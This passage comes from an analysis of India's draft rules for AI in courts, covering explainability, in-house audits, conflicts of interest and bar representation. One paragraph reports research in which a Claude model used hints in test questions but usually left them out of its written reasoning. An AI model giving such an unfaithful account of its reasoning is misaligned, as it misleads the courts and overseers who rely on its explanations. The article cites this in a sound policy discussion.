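National Law University, Jodhpur says that sending a complaint to the court that used the tool creates a conflict of interest, and notes that regulation 52 provides no appeal. The trial court is still the best place to start correcting a wrong word in a transcript, because it has the recording and the witness lives nearby. But a complaint that the judge relied improperly on AI should go to a higher court. The university proposes sending appeals from district courts to the High Court's AI Committee, but that committee approved the tool, so the conflict would remain.

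### Whether the tools could meet the explainability standard

The convicted man could also rely on regulation 20(1)(e), which bans "opaque, or unexplainable" AI where it may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. If nobody can explain why the program wrote *saath*, he could argue that its use was prohibited all along and that regulation 52 applies.

Under the draft's standard, an account must be both true and simple enough for a layperson. An engineer could truthfully explain that the program turned the sound into numbers, passed them through millions of learned weights and gave *saath* a slightly higher score than *saat*, but that would not help the convicted man understand the mistake.

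A large language model has the opposite problem, since its explanation will be simple but may be false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better.

LiveLaw reports that SCAORA considers the draft contradictory because it requires explainability but allows courts to use opaque systems under heightened scrutiny. SCAORA also describes a "black box paradox", in which judges and court officers are responsible for output whose reasoning nobody can follow. It wants to ban opaque AI from high-risk uses. The table estimates how the main permitted tools would fare.

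| Permitted tool | Could it give a simple and true account? | What could a court check instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic summonses | Yes, if it follows fixed rules | The case record |
| Defect checker | Yes, if it applies fixed rules, such as a missing fee receipt | The filing |
| Transcription | No | The recording |
| Translation | No | The original, with someone who reads both languages |
| Research and summaries | Only partly, since it can link to its sources but not reliably explain what it left out | The full file or judgment |

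The tools that meet the standard are mostly those that need AI least. A defender of AI could argue that people cannot fully explain themselves either. A stenographer who typed the wrong number could say only that she misheard, and nobody would say she had acted unlawfully. This argument is convincing where a court can check the output against a source, but not for a tool that recommends refusing bail, because the accused can challenge only the reasons.

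National Law University, Jodhpur would keep strict explainability for systems that directly affect liberty or the outcome of a case, and accept documentation and evidence of reliability for lower-risk tools such as translation. But the level of risk would have to depend on how a tool is used, because a translated confession can decide a case. Mishra and colleagues would prefer a recognised international standard for assessing explainability. Chambers suggests that courts disclose a system's limitations and margin of error. A published warning that the program confuses *saat* with *saath* would have helped the convicted man more than any explanation of how it works.

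### In-house audits

Regulation 38 requires technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year. They must take place "in-house", and nobody may share source code, algorithms, datasets or other details of a system's architecture with a third party "for an audit outside the Court premises". The draft gives no reason for this restriction, but the likely one is security, since leaked code could help an attacker and a leaked dataset could expose witnesses.

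CAAS, whose members include professional auditors, replies that "no entity audits itself". It accepts the security concern and proposes that the Apex Body choose independent auditors who have security clearance and a duty of confidentiality. They would work only on court premises, using court equipment, and nothing would leave the building.

The existing wording might already allow independent auditors to work on site. "In-house" could mean that court staff must do the audit or only that it must happen inside the court, and the ban on sharing applies to audits outside the premises. But a cautious registrar would probably read "in-house" as excluding outsiders, so the committee should explicitly allow independent auditors on site.

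The case for outside auditors is stronger than CAAS suggests because a High Court's internal auditors would not be independent of it. The Secretariat would audit privately supplied tools and report to the Appropriate Authority, which in a High Court is the committee of judges that approved them. A district judge would head the Secretariat, and the High Court controls district judges' postings and discipline. The district judge would need some courage to report that the High Court had approved a bad program.

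Chambers doubts that courts have the technical capacity to audit complex systems every year. It cites a February 2026 report by two research organisations, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, which found that Indian courts had mostly adopted AI ad hoc, with poor documentation, and more because of individual enthusiasts than institutional policy. National Law University, Jodhpur, recommends help from bodies such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, or from a panel of vetted firms like the one used by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government.

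The university would also restrict access to source code but let outsiders carry out a "functional behaviour audit". This distinction would resolve much of the dispute. To find the *saat* error, an auditor needs recordings, correct transcripts and a copy of the program to run, but not its code. The court would not have the code for many commercial systems anyway. The recordings are sensitive, so CAAS's rule that nothing leaves the building would still be useful.

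The draft regulation would keep audits on court premises, but Mishra and colleagues note that most AI depends on cloud or third-party hosting, which makes an on-site audit harder. They propose hosting court AI on infrastructure under sovereign control, expressly allowing external audits, and requiring rules on conflicts of interest. Without such rules, a large technology firm could audit a court's software one year and bid to replace it the next.

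### Promoting AI and policing it

Under Regulation 22, the Apex Body would both regulate AI in the judiciary and promote innovation. Two of its committees, the Judicial Committee and the Case and Data Management Committee, would "innovate, develop and deploy" tools. The same hierarchy would then approve, audit and review them. Mishra and colleagues argue that a body cannot independently oversee systems it builds, and note that nobody outside the Apex Body would review its decisions.

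This concern has a well-known precedent in the United States Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. The stakes are lower in a court registry, but the incentive is similar. A committee that has spent two years and a large budget on an AI research assistant will not want to find that it misses relevant precedents.

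The committee could reply that courts need people who understand the technology, and that India has too few of them to staff separate organisations for building and regulating it. The full separation that Mishra and colleagues propose would also enlarge a structure that others already find too large. Independent audits would be a cheaper remedy, and a better one if the findings on tools that the judiciary built itself were public.

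Mishra and colleagues also object to having serving government officers on the Cyber Security Committee, because they believe the executive should be institutionally separate from the courts. They would admit such officers only on deputation, after their departments had formally released them. This is a sensible precaution, because the government is so often a party to litigation.

### Lawyers' seats and the size of the structure

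SCAORA argues that the proposed bodies largely exclude practising advocates, according to Bar and Bench. The draft rules do require the Apex Body to have at least one advocate with expertise in technology or privacy law, and CoRE-AI's experts to include lawyers. But the Chief Justice of India would choose the advocate on the Apex Body, and the AI Committees, which would approve most tools, have no seat for a lawyer.

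SCAORA wants its president or a nominee on the Apex Body, and practising advocates on the AI Committees, the Judicial Committee and the Case and Data Management Committee. Its members file cases in the Supreme Court, so they would be less familiar with problems in district courts, such as a transcription program that fails in Bihar. A local trial lawyer on each AI Committee would probably notice more problems than another member in Delhi. CAAS would make recognised bar associations and professional bodies permanent invitees of the AI Committees. It would also require the committees to hold a consultation every year, rather than leaving them the option to call for suggestions.

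SCAORA also calls the structure excessively bureaucratic. If every High Court adopted the rules, India would have the Apex Body, its five committees, a sub-committee on rules, CoRE-AI, 26 AI Committees and 26 Secretariats. That makes 60 bodies, not counting the authorities that would verify AI-generated content. Each year, the AI Committees would report to their Chief Justices, the High Courts and tribunals would publish transparency reports, and the Apex Body would publish a governance report.

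Small High Courts would struggle most to form an AI Committee, which needs at least three judges. The Sikkim High Court has only three sanctioned posts, including the Chief Justice's, so all its judges would have to serve, and one of them would need five years' standing. The committee could let small High Courts share an AI Committee and a Secretariat if each Chief Justice agreed.

National Law University, Jodhpur suggests that the Apex Body vet each underlying AI model once, for safety and the origin of its training data. The AI Committees would then approve particular uses of the models that pass. The 25 High Courts would not each have to study the same model, but each could still test it on its own languages and cases.

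### A slower start

SCAORA recommends a phased rollout, in which courts would not use AI for functions that directly affect litigants, including administrative tools that materially influence the outcome of cases, until adequate safeguards were in place. It also wants technical, legal, ethical and security audits of existing tools, including SUPACE, SUVAS and AI transcription, before the new rules take effect. The one-year compliance review in regulation 41 would come only afterwards.

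Mishra and colleagues point out that a compliance review would not show whether a tool works. They found no published assessment of the error rates of SUVAS, SUPACE or the other tools in use, or of whether these tools had achieved their aims. They want independent evaluation to be a condition of the tools' continued use in courts.

The Secretariats could start by evaluating the tools that can do the most damage, rather than suspend every existing tool until it has been evaluated. Suspending them all would cause its own harm, especially in courts that no longer have enough stenographers. Tools that transcribe witness testimony should come first, because Kerala's trial courts already have to use them and evaluating them requires little more than the recordings and people to listen.
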